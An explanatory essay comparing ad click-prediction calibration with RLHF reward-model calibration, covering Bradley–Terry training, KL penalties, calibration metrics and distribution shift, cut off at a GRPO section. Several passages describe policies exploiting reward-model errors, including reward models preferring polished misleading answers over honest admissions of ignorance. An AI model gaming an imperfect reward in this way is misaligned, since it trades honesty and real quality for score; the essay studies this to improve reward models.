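# What ad click prediction teaches about keeping reward models calibrated

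## How click predictors and reward models work

The click-through rate (CTR) of an online ad is the share of its showings that end in a click. A predicted CTR is a model's estimate of how likely a person is to click on a particular ad in a particular context, such as a search. Search engines make these predictions billions of times a day and use them to choose which ads to show and how much to charge advertisers.

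A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on judgments, often human ones, about which of two responses is better. They then use its scores to train the language model, which in this setting is called the policy. Some papers call the reward model a preference model.

Click predictors and reward models both use records of past choices to produce a number, which then drives a decision that no person checks. For more than a decade, advertising platforms have published their methods for keeping that number accurate. Reward model developers also need accurate numbers, but they have far fewer labels, and their training process exploits any error much more heavily. How much of the advertising practice applies to reward models depends on how similarly the two systems work.

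### One ad request

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes what happens at Google when someone enters a search such as "yarn for sale". The system collects candidate ads by matching the query to keywords that advertisers have chosen. An auction then determines whether any of these ads appear, in what order, and what each advertiser pays if the user clicks. The auction uses the advertisers' bids and a model's estimate of the probability that the user will click each candidate ad, given the query.

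The yarn query comes from *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho et al., 2022), a later account of Google's search ads. In its hypothetical example, the predicted CTR is 15.3% for one yarn shop's ad and 10.4% for another's. Suppose the first shop bids 50 cents a click and the second bids 80 cents. Advertisers pay only for clicks, so the expected value of showing an ad once is the bid times the predicted CTR, which is 7.65 cents for the first shop and 8.32 cents for the second. The second shop wins despite its lower predicted CTR. With one slot to fill, a standard auction rule charges the winner the lowest price per click at which it would still have won, which is 7.65 cents divided by 0.104, or about 74 cents.

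The auction therefore uses the predicted CTR both to rank the ads and to set the price. If the model had predicted a 9.5% CTR for the second shop, the first shop would have won, so an error of less than one percentage point would have changed both the ad on the page and the price. The auction can also show no ad. Anil and colleagues point out that ad systems often do this, and that they must therefore compare the value of each ad with that of an empty space. Knowing which ad is better isn't enough to make that comparison.

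The user now clicks or doesn't, and the system logs an example: a list of features x (words in the query, words in the ad, other facts about the ad) and a label y, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The 2013 model was a logistic regression, which computes

p = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one learned weight per feature, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. After seeing the label, the model incurs the logistic loss

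−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

which is small when the model gave a high probability to what then happened. The gradient of this loss is (p − y)x, or prediction minus outcome, applied to the features present. If the model predicted 10.4% and the user clicked, the weights get an upward push proportional to 0.896. If the user ignored the ad, they get a downward push proportional to 0.104. Many small pushes down and a few large pushes up cancel when the prediction matches the frequency of clicks, and this is why the loss suits a system that needs honest probabilities.

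By 2022 Google had replaced the single layer of weights with a deep neural network, but kept the logistic function as the last step and the logistic loss as the main loss. Training makes one pass over the log in chronological order and continues as new examples arrive, so today's clicks and non-clicks affect the predictions used to choose later ads.

### One reward-model cycle

The fullest public account of the reward model loop is Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a language model. At each turn the worker wrote a message (the prompt), saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The interface recorded how strongly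 the worker preferred the chosen response, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary choices.

To learn from such choices, a reward model needs a link between its scores and human decisions. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring response A to response B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's score:

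P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)).

The difference inside the brackets is the score gap. A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means that about 73% of choices should go to A, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training minimises the average, over all pairs in the dataset, of

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below the rejected one, the loss is about 2.13, and the update is larger.

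Once trained on pairs, the reward model can score a single response to a prompt, so developers can grade any number of new responses without asking people to judge them. Bai and colleagues trained their policy on 137,000 prompts from their dataset and another 369,000 that a language model had written.

The scores have two common uses. Best-of-n draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Bai and colleagues mostly used n = 16. This method doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only find responses that the model would already write occasionally. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure, from collecting human choices to updating the language model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

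Left alone, reinforcement learning may carry the policy a long way from the fluent model it started as. Developers therefore often subtract a KL penalty from the reward:

total reward = r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the starting model's. The coefficient β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Best-of-16 can move the distribution of responses by at most log 16, or about 2.8 units. For reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues mention that the divergence typically stayed below 100, and they set β to 0.001, so the penalty was usually under 0.1 points. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 0.1-point difference in reward shifts a 50% preference to only 52.5%. They suspected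 the penalty might be unnecessary. Including a KL penalty in the formula doesn't guarantee that it will constrain the policy much.

Bai and colleagues then had crowdworkers compare the new policy's responses. They mixed these comparisons with the old data, trained a new reward model, and trained another policy against it. They repeated this cycle roughly once a week for about five weeks.

### The same regression underneath

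*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes reward-model training as "logistic regression on reward differences", and the description is exact. Click predictors and reward models both end in a logistic function and minimise the negative log of the probability they gave to the observed choice. In both, the gradient is prediction minus outcome. The click predictor applies the logistic function to one item's score, while the reward model applies it to the difference between two items' scores.

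Adding 5 points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities for that prompt unchanged, because the 5 cancels. Zhao proves this for any shift that depends only on the prompt. But adding 5 points to the yarn ad's inner score raises its predicted CTR from 10.4% to about 94.5%. A click predictor in effect compares every ad with "no click", whose score is fixed at zero, while a reward model compares responses only with each other. Millions of clicks and non-clicks therefore determine the level of a click prediction, but comparisons between responses don't determine the level of a reward.

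### Labels and pressure

The two settings differ most in the supply of labels. Google's model trains on more than 100 billion examples and handles well over 100,000 prediction requests a second. Anil and colleagues have so many examples that they discard many of them. They limit how far back the data go and keep only a sample of the non-clicks, which they give extra weight to correct for the sampling.

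Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000 comparisons. The Google system makes more predictions than that in two seconds. Public preference datasets are similar in size to Bai's. The three that Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) considered for *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented training recipe from Amazon, originally had 38,459, 84,402 and 112,052 pairs. Near the top of the range, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and trained on 26 million. People checked labels only in a first stage of about one million pairs, and language models did much of the labelling even there. After that, language models and earlier reward models did all of the checking, so most of the labels rest on the combined judgment of several models about what people would like. Even 26 million is almost 4,000 times smaller than Google's figure.

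A reward model's mistakes are under more pressure than a click model's. An advertiser can rewrite a headline to attract clicks, but can only infer the click model's predictions from how often the ad is shown and what it costs. A policy in training gets a score for every response it produces, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, training will tend to produce more of it, whether or not people would like the result. Bai and colleagues say much the same about their own preference models, and the highest scores deserve particular suspicion.

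| | Click predictor | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | The probability of a click on one ad in one context | The probability that a person prefers one response to another, by way of a score for each |
| Where labels come from | Users, as a by-product of searching and browsing | Paid annotators, users who vote on responses, or other AI models |
| How many labels, and how fast | Over 100 billion examples for Anil and colleagues, with more arriving all the time | Tens of thousands to tens of millions of pairs, in batches; roughly weekly for Bai and colleagues |
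| What the prediction decides | Which ads appear, in what order and at what price | Which of n responses survives, or which way the policy's weights move |
| Who can exploit its errors | Advertisers, who see the model's behaviour only indirectly | The policy, because training moves it towards anything the model overrates |

### Two ways for the data to move

A model is trained on past data, and later data can differ in two ways. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. In concept drift, the relation itself changes.

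In the yarn ads example, covariate shift happens if cold weather brings a wave of first-time knitters with unfamiliar queries, but each kind of query still leads to clicks at its old rate. The old examples are still accurate, but too few of them are about beginners. Concept drift happens if the first shop becomes known for late deliveries, and the click rate for the same ad on the same query falls from 15.3% to 12%. The old examples then reflect the wrong click rate, and more of them would make the model worse. Anil and colleagues warn that a figure like 15.3% is not fixed in the way a correct translation is.

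With reward models, training the policy causes covariate shift, because as the policy improves, its responses move away from the ones people compared. Bai and colleagues saw this with harmful requests, where the policy's scores rose into the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, a region with few examples to learn from. Some of their earlier policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Concept drift is harder to detect. Bai and colleagues also noticed that the measured quality gaps between some of their models had shrunk since an earlier study. They attributed this mainly to a change in how they sampled responses, but also guessed that workers used to better models might have come to expect more, which their data can't confirm or rule out.

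Constant retraining on fresh clicks helps an ad platform both when it has too few labels and when its labels are out of date, so the platform can be a little careless about telling the two problems apart. A team that gets 22,000 new comparisons in five weeks, as Bai and colleagues did in their last phase, has more reason to check which problem it has.

### Where learned reward models are used now

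Much of the training that might once have used a reward model now uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known answer or whether software passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, advises making a task verifiable wherever possible, because a program takes little compute, is consistent, and is hard to game as long as the check matches the goal. Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so training for it still uses learned rewards.

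Chang and colleagues use a Bradley–Terry reward model (one of the Skywork models) only in the last of their recipe's eight stages, to limit how long training can exploit it. That stage raised the win rate on a benchmark of hard open-ended prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%, with another language model as the judge. They left instruction-following and tool-use prompts out of this stage because the reward model didn't reliably detect whether a response met complex constraints.

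For open-ended tasks, the main alternative to a scalar reward model is a language model that grades against a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula. Each prompt has a list of criteria with positive or negative weights, and the grader answers yes or no to each. The reward is the sum of the weights for the criteria marked yes, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, a response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and commits the fault in the third earns (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes rubrics as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional scalar reward model altogether and trains the policy network to act as its own rubric-guided judge.

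Some recent reward models still learn from human preference data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) both use a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two responses before it scores them, and its training data include human preferences. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) trains a model of this type on preference pairs with a log-sigmoid loss like the one used for scalar reward models. The model outputs its confidence that a response would beat a fixed reference response, and this confidence is used to compute the reward. A developer can ask whether responses given 70% confidence beat the reference about 70% of the time, just as an ad platform asks whether its predicted click probabilities match actual click rates.

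## What it means for a prediction to be calibrated

A model is calibrated if, for every probability p that it predicts, the event happens in a share p of the cases given that prediction. If a calibrated click predictor gives 10% to each of 2,000 ad showings, about 200 of them should end in clicks. Calibration is judged over a group of showings because the user either clicks or doesn't on any single one, which can't show whether 10% was right.

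Calibration is relative to a particular distribution of examples. A model can be calibrated on last month's searches but not on today's, or on all users together but not on the users of any one country. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it names the distribution, which is often the most important part.

### Averages can hide errors

The simplest check in advertising is the calibration ratio, which is the average predicted rate divided by the average observed rate. A ratio of 1.2 means the model predicted 20% more clicks than occurred.

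Suppose a system shows an ad 1,000 times on phones and 1,000 times on computers, and the model predicts a 10% chance of a click every time. Phone users click 50 times and computer users 150 times. The model predicted 200 clicks in total and the ad got 200, so the overall ratio of predicted to actual clicks is 1. But the ratio on phones is 100/50, or 2, and on computers it is 100/150, or about 0.67. If the advertiser bids 50 cents a click, the auction values every showing at 5 cents, although a showing is worth 2.5 cents on a phone and 7.5 cents on a computer. Computing the ratio separately for each slice of the data, in this case phones and computers, reveals the error.

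A ratio of 1 can also hide errors in the opposite direction. Suppose a model predicts 5% for half of the showings and 15% for the other half, while both halves actually get clicks 10% of the time. The average is right and both predictions are wrong. Binned calibration catches this. It sorts the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

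ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |average prediction in bin b − observed frequency in bin b|.

Here the gap is 5 percentage points in both bins, so the ECE is 5 points.

Yet the model that predicted 10% for every phone and computer has an ECE of zero, because all of its predictions fall in one bin and 10% of the cases in that bin are clicks. It is calibrated on the whole population but badly off on both devices. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives a weather example of the same problem. One forecast is 60% sun, 30% rain and 10% snow, and another is 40% sun, 30% rain and 30% snow. The two are equally common. If it rains on 20% of the days with the first forecast and 40% of the days with the second, it rains on 30% of all days with a 30% rain forecast. The rain forecasts are therefore calibrated overall, even though 30% is too high for the first kind of day and too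 low for the second.

ECE also works poorly for rare events, because it measures absolute differences. If a model predicts 2% everywhere and the true click rate is 1%, the ECE is only one percentage point, but the calibration ratio is 2 and the auction values every showing at twice its worth. Thies and colleagues had this problem with rankings of 15 films. There are so many possible rankings that each has a tiny probability, so the ECE stays close to zero almost regardless of how good the predictions are. They suggest trying relative measures instead. One such measure is the calibration ratio for each slice, which suits click rates of a few percent.

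### Ranking, information and log loss

Two more models make predictions on the phone and computer data. The exact model predicts the true rates, 5% on phones and 15% on computers. The doubled model predicts twice those rates, 10% and 30%. The flat model is the original one, which predicts 10% everywhere.

The flat and exact models both have an ECE of zero, but the exact model is much more useful because its predictions separate likely clicks from unlikely ones. Calibration doesn't measure this property, which is called informativeness. Anyone who knows the average click rate can build a calibrated model by always predicting it.

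Ranking quality is separate from calibration. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen clicked showing had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen unclicked one, with ties counting half. The flat model's AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The exact and doubled models both have an AUC of about 0.64, since doubling every prediction leaves their order unchanged. AUC therefore can't distinguish these two models, though the doubled model overvalues every showing by a factor of two. Accuracy is even less useful because it is the same for all three models. They all put every showing below 50%, so in a forced choice between "click" and "no click" they would predict "no click" every time and be right 90% of the time.

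Log loss, or logistic loss, which click predictors minimise in training, rises with both poor calibration and poor information. The flat model's average loss is 0.325, the exact model's 0.311 and the doubled model's 0.349. Most of each loss comes from the unpredictability of individual clicks. Even the exact model would need information besides the device to get below 0.311.

A log loss means little until someone compares it with the base rate. When 10% of showings get clicks, always predicting 10% costs 0.325. When 2% do, always predicting 2% costs only 0.098. A loss of 0.12 would be excellent on the first set of data and worse than the simplest possible guess on the second. He, Pan and colleagues at Facebook dealt with this in 2014 by dividing the loss by the loss of a model that always predicts the average click rate p̄. They called the result normalized entropy (NE):

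NE = [−(1/N) Σ_i (y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i))] / [−(p̄ log p̄ + (1 − p̄) log(1 − p̄))].

An NE of 1 means that the model does no better than the average rate, and lower is better.

| Model | Predictions (phone, computer) | Calibration ratio | Slice ratios | ECE | AUC | Log loss | NE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10%, 10% | 1 | 2 and 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.325 | 1.00 |
| Exact | 5%, 15% | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.311 | 0.96 |
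| Doubled | 10%, 30% | 2 | 2 and 2 | 10 points | 0.64 | 0.349 | 1.08 |

The doubled model ranks ads better than the flat model but has a worse NE, because the error in its scale raises NE more than its information about the ads lowers it.

NE on a slice should be calculated using that slice's own base rate. On phones, the flat model's log loss is 0.215, while always predicting the phone base rate of 5% gives 0.199. Dividing the first by the second gives an NE of 1.08, so the flat model does worse on phones than that constant prediction. Dividing instead by 0.325, the base-rate log loss for all devices, gives 0.66, which would make the model look much better than a constant prediction.

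### From clicks to pairs of responses

Reward models learn from pairs of responses. If a dataset lists each pair in random order, people prefer the first response half the time, whatever the topic. A model that always predicts this 50% base rate has a log loss of log 2, or 0.693, on every slice of the data. Because this baseline is the same for every slice, log losses on different slices can be compared without dividing by it.

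This only works if the order of the two responses is random. Preference datasets usually store the chosen response first, so the label "people preferred the first response" is true in every row. If a reward model gives some of these chosen responses a 30% chance of being preferred, the 30% bin contains only successes, and the observed frequency is 100% even if the model is perfectly calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, solves this by counting every pair in both orders. A pair from the 30% bin then appears once as a 30% prediction that came true and once as a 70% prediction that didn't.

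Slices still differ in how much people disagree. If 90% of people would prefer the same response in every pair on some topic, a perfect reward model has a log loss of 0.325 there. If only 60% would, the perfect model's loss is 0.673, barely better than a coin flip, so a high loss on that topic isn't a fault of the model.

Disagreement of this size is common. On about 320 test pairs in Bai and colleagues' study, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Agreement this low can occur even when most people prefer the same response. If a population splits 75 to 25 on a pair, two people drawn from it will agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A calibrated reward model should give the more popular response in such a pair a 75% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1.

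The accuracy of reward models also varies widely between topics. *DualEval* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, tested two reward models on pairs in which people had picked a clear winner. The public model picked the same winner in 57% of 195 coding pairs and 71% of 120 maths pairs, and the proprietary model did so in 74% and 88%. Because the proprietary model did better on the same coding pairs, noisy labels can't explain all of the public model's errors. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the public model's probabilities are overconfident. If it gives its preferred coding responses about a 57% chance of winning on average, it isn't overconfident on average, but if it gives them 80%, a developer who relies on its score gaps will trust them far too much.

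Pairs of equally good responses are a good place to look for such overconfidence. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared reward scores with average human ratings of alternative answers to open-ended questions. Reward models gave diverging scores to answers that people rated about the same, and their scores followed the human ratings less closely where annotators disagreed. Some weakening of the correlation is unavoidable when all the answers are of similar quality, even for a good judge. The diverging scores are more worrying, because a calibrated model should give equally good answers nearly equal scores.

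### What a score gap means

For a Bradley–Terry reward model, calibration is a statement about score gaps. Among pairs with a gap of Δ, people should prefer the higher-scored response at a rate of

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

At a score gap of 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose the higher-scored response in 73% of pairs. The model is overconfident if they choose it in only 65% of such pairs, and underconfident if they choose it in 80%. Plotting the observed rate against the gap gives a calibration curve, which follows the logistic curve if the model is calibrated.

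A single reward score can't be read as a probability, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point for developers who want to use a score as the chance that an answer is correct, for example to decide whether to pass a question to a stronger model. They need an extra step to convert scores into probabilities. Zhao recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy and calibration on held-out pairs and by the behaviour it produces, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

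The free constant can cause trouble for developers who train several reward models and use the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty. Suppose one model scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 13 and 11. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the models make the same prediction about the pair, but the standard deviation of their scores for the first response is about 7. *RewardUQ* therefore includes a training penalty that pulls scores towards zero, and describes this as a crucial step that people often overlook.

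Multiplying the scores changes the predicted preferences, unlike adding a constant to all of them. Doubling every score turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%, but the model still picks the same winner in every pair. Pairwise accuracy, which most reward model benchmarks report, therefore stays the same, just as AUC is the same for the exact click model and the doubled one.

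Some papers use "calibrated" in another sense. *InfAlign* (2024) calls a reward model calibrated when a response's score equals its rank among the responses the starting model would write to the same prompt. It used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, and found the model miscalibrated on most of them, to varying degrees. This doesn't conflict with any finding about score gaps, because a model could predict human choices perfectly and still fail the rank test.

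### Calibration curves on familiar data

Bai and colleagues published early calibration curves for reward models of this kind in 2022. They held back 35% of their comparisons to get better statistics, and plotted how often the model agreed with crowdworkers at each score gap. Models trained and tested only on helpfulness data followed the logistic curve very closely. Those trained and tested on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning crowdworkers chose the higher-scored response a little more often than the gap implied.

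Bai and colleagues cared about calibration because they were about to use the scores as rewards. If the gaps between scores are calibrated, a gain in reward converts into a win rate, or into Elo points, the units used to rate chess players, at about 174 Elo points for each point of reward. They said this conversion requires that the people using the model resemble the crowdworkers and that the scores stay within the range the calibration study covered.

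Recent papers report calibration as a single expected calibration error (ECE) more often than as a curve, and their figures measure different things. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on 186,000 examples of users' reactions in real conversations instead of on preference pairs. Its ECE on a standard benchmark was 2.76%, against 8.81% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. Before measuring, they fitted a two-parameter recalibration map on half of that benchmark, so the figures show the error left after a correction tuned to the test distribution, not how far a user could trust the original score gaps.

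*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) avoids the problem of a meaningless single score by having the model assign probabilities to levels of quality. The calibration test grouped these levels into bad, normal and good. On RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs, the model's best version had an ECE of 5.2%, compared with 26.7% for an ordinary language model of the same size. Each probability is about a single response, so the 5.2% can't be compared with an ECE for score gaps.

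### Calibration with more than two responses

Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of several responses, and calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration for that task. Pairwise calibration is about which of two items comes first, top-k calibration is about which items take the first k places and in what order, and full-ranking calibration is about the complete order. Thies and colleagues prove that full-ranking calibration implies the other two, and that in general neither pairwise nor top-k calibration implies the other.

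In one of their examples, a model is calibrated on every pair of items but gives the wrong probability that an item comes first. Three items A, B and C are equally good, so each of the six possible orders has a probability of 1/6. The model gives 1/3 to ABC, 1/3 to CBA, and 1/12 to each of the other four. The probabilities of the orders in which A comes before B add up to 1/2, which is correct, and the same holds for the other two pairs. But the model gives B only a 1/6 chance of coming first, when the true chance is 1/3.

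A reward model with one score per response can't produce this exact pattern, because if every pair is even then all the scores are equal. It needs some rule to get from scores to a winner, though, and the usual one is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. The probability that response i is the best is

e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j).

Applying a softmax to scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 gives the first response a 61% chance of being preferred over the other three. Using softmax this way is an additional assumption, and a model whose pairwise predictions are accurate can still give the wrong probabilities for a choice among four responses.

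Thies and colleagues applied this rule to the Bradley–Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. They converted each model's four scores into probabilities, pooled the probabilities from all prompts and computed the ECE with ten bins. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but some models did well on one measure and less well on the other.

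They then checked how closely the ranking of models by ECE matched the ranking by accuracy in each category. The match was closest for Focus, which tests whether a reward model detects off-topic answers, and for Safety, and weakest for Math and for Precise IF, which tests whether a response follows exact instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that answers can be more or less on topic or safe, so confidence can rise gradually with quality, whereas one small mistake can invalidate a proof or violate an instruction.

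The test used one ECE per model for all categories together, so it can't show that reward models are poorly calibrated on maths. It also measured the scores against the benchmark's correct answers, while a Bradley–Terry score gap is supposed to predict what people prefer. A model that gave all four responses 25% every time would have had a perfect ECE, so the figure needs an accuracy score beside it.

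### Away from the training data

The curves from Bai and colleagues cover crowdworkers' judgments of responses written by models like those in the training data. The paper also tests the reward model on a small set of comparisons that Anthropic researchers wrote by hand. The model got 86% of them right but was confidently wrong on three. In each of the three, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one gave a thorough, polished and misleading answer. In one, a made-up explanation of the US presidential election that gave the wrong number of electors scored well above an honest "I don't know". Bai and colleagues suggest that the model may have made these errors because it had never trained on responses written by people.

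*RewardUQ*, a larger and more recent test, trained reward models of many sizes, mostly on about 62,000 pairs with AI-generated labels, and tested them on RewardBench. The ECE was typically below 0.1, or 10 points. During development, the project had looked for settings with an ECE under 0.05 on held-out pairs from the training source, so calibration may have worsened somewhat on RewardBench, but most of it remained. The smallest models had a low ECE partly because their predictions clustered around 50%. Their predictions further from 50% were slightly overconfident.

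An older paper, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), has the most direct test of distribution shift. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues tested a small reward model on human preferences between English summaries. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

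| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts alone made the model slightly less accurate and somewhat better calibrated. Translating the responses damaged both.

LeVine and colleagues also corrupted the text by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. When they corrupted a few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and the model became overconfident. When they corrupted most of the words, confidence fell too, and the ECE was better than on clean text. By then the responses were close to nonsense, and the original human preferences may no longer have applied. A model that predicts about 50% for such responses is well calibrated, but its predictions are useless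 for choosing between them.

LeVine and colleagues tested one small model from 2023, and neither translation nor random words closely resemble what a policy writes during training. But reinforcement learning usually keeps the prompts and changes the responses, and it starts from text much like the training data. In their tests, modest changes to the responses were the ones that left the reward model overconfident.

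## When the scale of a reward matters and when ranking is enough

A reward model can be badly calibrated and still rank every response correctly. Calibration methods from advertising are therefore worth borrowing only if the reward is used for more than ranking.

In advertising, the scale of a prediction usually matters, because the auction multiplies the predicted click-through rate by a bid and uses it to set the price and to decide whether to show the ad or leave the space empty. How much it matters depends on the payment scheme. In *Ranking and Calibrating Click-Attributed Purchases in Performance Display Advertising*, Chaudhuri, Bagherjeiran and Liu (2017) studied a bidder that pays each time an ad is shown but earns money only if the user clicks and then buys. If the chance of a purchase is 0.01% and the sale is worth $50, showing the ad is worth half a cent. A bidder that mistakenly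 doubles the probability will bid one cent. Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that when advertisers pay per click, the order of the ads matters most. Their system uses a ranking model to pick a few ads, then a separate step to convert those ads' scores into purchase probabilities for the bids.

### Picking one response

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so applying any increasing function to them leaves the winner unchanged. A reward model could be overconfident on every pair without affecting which response is chosen, and recalibrating its probabilities would not help.

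Errors that favour one kind of response can change which response best-of-n picks. If the reward model scores long answers 1 point too high, a long answer will beat a short one that should win by half a point. Checking calibration by response length can reveal this error, so checking slices of the data is useful even for best-of-n, provided the slices separate kinds of response and not just kinds of prompt.

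### Training under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses the size of the gaps. This penalty is the most popular way to limit overoptimisation, in which further training raises the score but not the true quality, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty:

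π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Dividing the formula for response A by the one for response B removes Z(x):

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, A scores 1 point higher, and β is 1. The best policy then writes A 73% of the time. Doubling every score or halving β raises this to 88%. Developers usually choose β by trial and error, so they can correct for a uniform doubling without noticing it. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all scores for a prompt never changes the best policy.

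The formula describes the optimal policy, but a real run may stop well short of it. With the β of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a reward gap of only 0.01 would multiply the odds by about 22,000 at the optimum. In a run like that, the number of training steps probably limits how far the policy moves more than β does.

A scale error that differs between prompts is harder to undo. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time on both cooking and coding questions, but the reward model's gaps are correct on cooking and twice too large on coding. With β at 1, a policy that started out choosing A 50% of the time now chooses it 73% of the time on cooking and 88% on coding. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.11 on cooking and 0.33 on coding, three times as large, although people's preferences are no stronger on coding. No single β fixes both topics. The problem can be detected with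 a calibration curve for each topic, but not with pairwise accuracy.

Even perfectly calibrated gaps may push too hard at the top of the scale. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider two responses that people would prefer to a good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. The gap between them is about 2.3, so with a β of 1 training makes the second response ten times more likely relative to the first. Most people would see little difference between the two, and a learned model probably can't tell them apart reliably. Wang and colleagues therefore train on

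u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference. The factor of 10 shrinks to 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal. For helpfulness, it is the estimated 85th percentile of the scores that the starting model's own responses get. In their experiments with a small language model, the transformed reward gave higher win rates for the same KL divergence.

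### Adding rewards and setting thresholds

When developers combine several rewards, as many developers do, scale matters even for best-of-n. Suppose response A is 1 point more helpful than response B but 1.5 points less safe. With equal weights, B wins by half a point. If retraining the helpfulness model doubles the gaps between its scores, A wins by half a point, although neither model's ranking has changed.

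Adding two calibrated rewards can also go wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties, while another beats it 45% of the time on the first property and 99% on the second. Their summed log-odds are equal, at about 4.4, because the second response's excellent result on one property makes up for its poor result on the other. The transformed rewards are log probabilities, so adding them multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other. This assumes that the two judgments are independent given the response.

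Thresholds depend on scale too. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model for role-playing characters to select its own additional training data. For each unlabelled pair, the method added the score gap to another measure of the model's confidence. Pairs whose total was above an upper threshold went straight into the training set, and pairs below a lower one were candidates for rewriting. A retrained model then scored the rest again. If the retrained model has larger gaps, more pairs will pass the same threshold even if the model is no more accurate. If the gaps are twice as large as they should be, people agree with the model on only 73% of pairs with a gap of 2, instead of 88%, so more wrong labels enter the training set.

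Abstention usually needs a threshold on a single score. A system might decline to answer, or ask a person for help, when its best response scores too low. The constant for each prompt doesn't cancel when one score is compared with a fixed threshold, so the same threshold can be strict on one prompt and lenient on another. Ad platforms can treat leaving the space empty as a natural zero, but Bradley–Terry scores have no zero unless the developer supplies a reference response, as Wang and colleagues do. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead labels some training responses as good, normal or bad to tie the model's ratings to fixed levels of quality. Across four model sizes, this changed average benchmark accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, so adding an absolute scale caused almost no loss in ranking ability.

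### What normalising within a group removes

Many training runs rescale rewards before using them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, draws a group of responses to each prompt and replaces each reward r_i with an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / s,

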